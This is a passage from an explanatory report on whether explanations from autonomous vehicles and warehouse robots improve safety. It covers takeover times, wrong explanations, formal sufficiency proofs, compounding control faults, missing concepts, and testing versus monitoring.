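Investigators can spend months looking for the cause of a crash, but a driver or operator who wants a reason while the machine is still moving may have only a few seconds. Even a faithful reason can therefore arrive too late to prevent harm. It can also take too many resources to prove, cover only one decision when the fault lies in a long series of them, or leave out something the system has no concept of.

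### Time to read and react

A person can prevent harm only by acting before it happens, but people take longer to absorb a reason than the machine takes to act. The warehouse robot picks an action every 100 milliseconds, and motor controllers often run every 10 or 20 milliseconds. Someone who reads four words a second needs two seconds to read "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing". In those two seconds, a planner like the robot's makes 20 more decisions, and a car on a motorway travels about 60 m.

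The best measurements of human reactions come from takeovers, in which an automated car asks its driver to resume control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a clear turn of the steering wheel or press of the brake pedal.

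| Takeovers | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers | 1.14 s (0.83 to 3.10 s, depending on the manufacturer) |
| 520 cases from the research literature | 2.72 s (0.69 to 19.79 s, depending on the study) |
| Young drivers with no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s |
| Young drivers with no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s |
| Older drivers who were reading, light traffic | 4.33 s |

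Averages understate the problem because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. The standard deviation in the heavy-traffic group was 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, as such data often do, about one driver in 90 would need more than 7 seconds. In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car asked for help 7 seconds from a collision site, while participants were busy with a memory task.

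A driver may respond quickly and still take over badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover quality also depends on mental load and on how well the driver understands the situation. These findings are the best reason to think an explanation could help. The 28 conditions that Liang and colleagues tabulate differ in the driver's age and activity, the urgency, the traffic, and whether the driver saw, heard or felt the request, but not in whether the request came with a reason.

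Asking the driver to take over earlier would leave more time to explain, but Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need and get worse when they have far too much. According to one study in their review, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Any explanation would have to fit into that buffer.

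A driver may not have time to read an explanation before acting. The University of York uses the Tempe crash to illustrate what a car might explain to its driver before asking for help. Uber's software first detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 113 m away and travelling at 45 mph. If the software had alerted the operator at once and she had taken the average 2.72 seconds to respond, she would have had 58 m left to stop, and hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 29 m. If the operator had first spent two seconds reading a reason, she would have had only 18 m left, and the car would still have hit the woman at about 28 mph.

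### What to say, and when

In an early simulator study, Koo and colleagues (2015) gave drivers messages about what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. According to the summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), safety improved when drivers heard both, but drivers preferred to hear only the reason. A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore have picked the less safe option.

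Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions. In one version, the explanation was accurate. In another, it correctly described what the car was doing but gave the wrong reason. In the third, both the description and the reason were wrong. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three.

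People were less comfortable relying on the car when it gave a wrong reason, and even less comfortable when it also misdescribed its action. Their ratings of its driving ability followed the same pattern, although the driving had not changed. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports from the same data that comfort was only moderate to low even when the explanations were accurate.

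Marking down the driving because of a wrong explanation is sensible if the explanation is faithful. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a parked van and still passes safely does so by luck. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the error isn't evidence about the driving. A passenger can't tell which kind of system is in the car.

The study also made errors unusually easy to notice, because participants saw the same drive with three different explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Both results are a problem for safety, because passengers may lose confidence in a car that drives well or keep their confidence in one whose reasons are false. The online studies of CW-Net found that its concepts corrected mistaken beliefs, but they did not test the second risk,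 because the concepts were not misleading in any of the recreated cases.

### Explanations that might reduce risk

*Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes using explanations in the seconds before a crash. In its example, an automated car finds an obstacle in its lane. It can brake but still hit the obstacle, swerve into the roadside posts, or move into the opposite lane, where another car is approaching. If it could explain its problem to the other car, that car might move over and leave enough room.

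They want engineers to decide at design time whether an explanation would help, in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that would resolve the conflict, such as the other car keeping to the far side of its lane.
2. Describe who might be in the other car's place, including their goals, beliefs and possible actions. It might be a certified automated car, an uncertified one or a human driver.
3. Work out which of these would be likely to cause a crash without an explanation.
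4. Add a perfect explanation to the model and check whether the risk becomes tolerable.

A certified car that prioritizes saving lives would make way once it recognized the problem, but an uncertified car might not, whatever information it received. Engineers would need another safety measure for these cases.

The perfect explanation in the last step takes no time, so the method initially ignores the time limit. Schwammberger and colleagues acknowledge this and require engineers to replace the assumption with a realistic one later, or give up on explaining. Another automated car could guarantee how quickly it will process a message, but a human can't. For a cyclist about to merge, the researchers prefer "Don't merge!" to "Please do not merge as this car cannot stop in time". This is good advice, but the shorter message no longer contains a reason.

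The proposal is untested, and the paper lists a user study in a simulator as a next step. The proposal is most promising for communication between machines, where the explanation would be a structured message that no person would have to read.

Explanations given after the event also avoid the time limit. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) explained takeover requests only afterwards, so the explanations could help only at the next request. Schwammberger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations improve understanding.

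Operators of remote vehicles often have more time. The seminar report edited by Greenyer and colleagues includes work by Francisco Chiyah Garcia, David Robb and Helen Hastie of Heriot-Watt University on explaining autonomous systems in natural language. Their group worked with underwater vehicles. An operator can't see such a vehicle and may want to ask why it is surfacing. The group had an expert describe possible reasons for the vehicle's behaviour, and used the descriptions to build a model that generates answers. *Explainable Autonomy*, published in 2018, reports an online study with operators in which the best answers gave several possible reasons in few words.

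At 1.5 m/s, such a vehicle travels only 15 m, usually through open water, in the ten seconds its operator spends reading an answer. The operator can then ask another question before deciding whether to abort the mission. An answer that lists several possible reasons helps the operator decide what to check next, but it can't be a faithful account of one decision.

### Proving that an explanation is sufficient

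Attribution scores come without a guarantee, and different methods can give different answers. Some researchers therefore look for explanations that a program can prove. A set of inputs *S* is a sufficient explanation if fixing those inputs forces the network to make the same decision, whatever values the others take:

$$\forall x' \in D:\quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* is the actual input, and *D* contains all the inputs that the proof has to consider.

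Suppose a tiny network receives three yes-or-no inputs and stops the robot if

$$3 \cdot \textit{hatching} + 2 \cdot \textit{worker} + 1 \cdot \textit{glare} \ge 3$$

The hatching, the worker and the glare are all present, and the robot stops. The hatching alone is a sufficient explanation because it contributes 3. The worker and the glare together are also sufficient because they add up to 3, but neither is enough alone.

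A common method starts with all the inputs and removes them one by one, keeping any whose removal would break the proof. If it tries removing the hatching first, the worker and the glare still force a stop, so it discards the hatching. It can't remove either of the other two, so the explanation is "worker and glare". This explanation is provably sufficient and has nothing superfluous, yet it leaves out the hatching, the input with the largest weight. If the method tries removing the worker first, it ends with "hatching". An engineer who gets only one of these explanations could easily assume it is complete.

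Finding the smallest sufficient set would avoid this dependence on order here, but it is much harder. Checking one set means proving that no combination of the remaining inputs changes the decision. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no input left free, and although verification software can rule out many at once, no known method does so quickly for every network. The number of possible sets to check also doubles with each input. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for neural networks, finding the smallest set belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems. The search would remain hard in general even if every check were instant.

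The robot's planner receives four frames of 448 × 448 pixels, or about 803,000 pixels in total. Removing them one at a time takes about 803,000 checks. At an optimistic one second per check, explaining a single decision would take over nine days.

Researchers have therefore worked with much smaller controllers. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) explains a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from low-resolution images. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) explains controllers on two navigation benchmarks. No proof of this kind seems to exist for anything close to a VLA with ten billion weights.

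The best reply is that nobody needs a proof for every decision. Investigators could spend days on a proof for a single disputed stop. They could also treat patches of 28 × 28 pixels as single inputs, which would cut the checks to 1,024 and take about 17 minutes at the same speed. This assumes that the checks finish, which is doubtful for a large network. Large patches also have the drawback described earlier, that one patch may contain both the hatching and the worker's boots.

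Choosing *D* is also difficult. If it includes every possible arrangement of pixels, the proof must cover images no camera would take, and the explanation may need to include most of the picture. If *D* includes only realistic images, someone has to define "realistic" mathematically.

### Faults that build up over many decisions

A machine's action changes what it senses next, so a fault can lie in a sequence of decisions even if each has a true and faithful reason. Suppose the warehouse robot steers back towards the middle of the aisle whenever it drifts away, but always corrects by too much:

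$$e_{t+1} = -1.2\, e_t$$

Here *e* is the robot's distance from the middle, positive to the left. It starts 5 cm to the left, and the rack is 30 cm from the middle on each side.

| Corrections so far | Position | Stated reason for the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 cm left | "Left of centre, steer right" |
| 1 | 6.0 cm right | "Right of centre, steer left" |
| 2 | 7.2 cm left | "Left of centre, steer right" |
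| 9 | 25.8 cm right | "Right of centre, steer left" |
| 10 | 31.0 cm left | None, because the robot has hit the rack |

None of the robot's reasons explains the collision, although every reason is grounded and the robot always steers in the direction it states. The reasons are also faithful, since the robot would not have steered if it had been in the middle. The factor of 1.2 caused the collision, and an engineer can see it only by comparing successive positions. With a factor of 0.8, the robot would have given the same reasons and settled in the middle.

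The same can happen between machines. Suppose robots drive in a queue at 1.5 m/s, and each slows down by 20% more than the one ahead. If the leader slows by 0.1 m/s, the fifteenth robot behind it has to stop. That robot's log contains "robot ahead slowed down", which is true and faithful, but an engineer would need the logs of the whole queue to explain the stop.

One reply is to explain longer stretches of behaviour. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) uses recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset to build a graph of what a vehicle does in each kind of situation, then adds desires and intentions to the graph. A user can ask what the vehicle intends to do, why it would take an action, and how it plans to fulfil an intention. But the graph is a separate model built from observed behaviour, so it can describe an intention that fits the recordings without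 showing what the controller computed. It would also probably describe the robot's intention as "return to the middle of the aisle", which is correct but does not reveal the fault.

Bassan and colleagues' proofs apply to the network itself and cover several steps at once, but each added step makes the problem larger. For the overcorrecting robot, ordinary control engineering is simpler. An engineer checks whether each correction leaves the robot closer to the middle, without asking why the robot chose it.

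### Things the explanation has no word for

An explanation made of known concepts can be true and still omit what matters. Suppose someone has spilled oil in an aisle, and the robot has concepts for people, forklifts, racks and pallets but none for slippery floors. It writes "aisle clear, keep speed". This explanation omits the oil, even though no objects are in the way and the robot did continue because it detected none.

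At 1.5 m/s, the robot normally needs 1.35 m to stop. If the oil halves its braking deceleration to 0.75 m/s², it needs 2.1 m. With a reliable clearance of 1.4 m, the record would show a grounded reason and a matching action, and would show that SR-1 was satisfied, even though the robot could not stop in time.

Evidence on real controllers is limited but supports the same conclusion. In the CW-Net road tests, a missing concept was a useful warning only because the driver could see the cyclist himself. In Foutter and colleagues' scenes with added hazards, even the best model rarely produced both appropriate text and an appropriate path. Their figure combines text and path errors, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to describe the hazard.

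An explanation can also fail to reflect sensor problems. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj degraded Alpamayo-R1's camera images, the planned path shifted even when the model's explanation stayed exactly the same. In those cases, the shift averaged about 0.5 m at each point, if it was spread evenly along the path. Some of these shifts may have been harmless, but someone relying on the explanation would have had no sign that fog or glare had changed the car's plan.

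A model that writes free text can in principle write "oil on the floor" even if no designer listed that concept, but it still has to recognize the oil and use that information when it chooses a path. SMIRK's safety cage instead detects unfamiliar input without naming what makes it unfamiliar. A spill that looks like a shadow might not trigger such a detector.

The indicator that reveals worn brakes would work better than either for the oil, because the first gentle stop in the aisle would show the weaker braking. The indicator doesn't need a concept for oil, but someone must have realized beforehand that braking strength can change.

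### Does safety need explanation at all?

These limits lead some people to conclude that safety should rest on testing and guarded operation instead. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) describes a philosophical dispute over a version of this view. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have good evidence from its past behaviour. Fan replies that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

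Doubts about the explanations themselves support Baron's side. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes opacity as a serious problem, particularly in areas such as criminal justice and health care, but it also reports the criticism that programs which explain a model after the fact merely rationalize its decisions. ORION's driving text reads like reasoning but steers the car about equally well with its words shuffled, so this worry also applies to vehicles.

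*Accuracy is not all you need!*, a 2026 paper on reasons to require explainability, takes the opposite position, arguing that people should avoid uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. In its view, an opaque system may still support a decision if people can explain the decision itself. Taken literally, the argument would rule out a learned planner that acts ten times a second, since no person could make decisions that quickly. But it rests partly on procedural fairness, which matters more when an official refuses someone a benefit than when a robot brakes.

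In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Marco Sanchi, a legal researcher at the University of Bologna, argues that EU law should require autonomous vehicles to be explainable, because explanations affect who bears responsibility and risk. The University of York also connects explanation mainly with accountability. It considers a vehicle safe if the vehicle identifies, assesses and reduces risks, and accountable if it does so in ways that users, developers and regulators can understand. A car could therefore be safe without being accountable, which is a reason to demand explanations even if Baron is right about trust.

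Whether safety itself needs explanation depends largely on how well past performance predicts future performance. For rare harms, it is hard to collect enough performance data. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. Retraining the network afterwards would weaken that evidence.

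Even a large test's results may not hold when conditions change. Suppose the warehouse robot stops for every worker on yellow hatching but for only 15% of workers on bare floor. In a test with 1,000 workers, 990 of them on hatching, it would stop for about 99%. In a new warehouse where half the workers stand on bare floor, it would stop for fewer than 58%. The 99% figure was accurate for the first warehouse, and more testing there would have given about the same result. The test would have exposed the weakness only if someone had counted the ten workers on bare floor separately, as an engineer who knew that the robot brakes for hatching would have done.

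Engineers could discover this without any explanation from the robot by testing workers on bare floor, but they would first need a reason to try it. Heat maps, concepts and stated reasons can help them choose which tests to run, even if these are too unreliable to replace the tests. This is a more modest role than explaining each decision to a driver, and the time limit hardly affects it.

Guarded operation handles this better, because a monitor for SR-1 with its own laser scanner stops the robot for workers on any floor. The monitor needs no explanation of the planner, provided that the scanner works and the braking values are right. But it enforces only the requirements someone has written, and the Cruise car seems to have lacked the one it needed.

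Researchers have little direct evidence on whether explanations help testers find dangerous faults in a learned controller. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that researchers have generally studied the safety and the explainability of end-to-end driving systems separately. A direct test would give two teams the same learned controller with hidden faults and the same testing budget, let only one team use explanations, and compare how many dangerous faults each finds.
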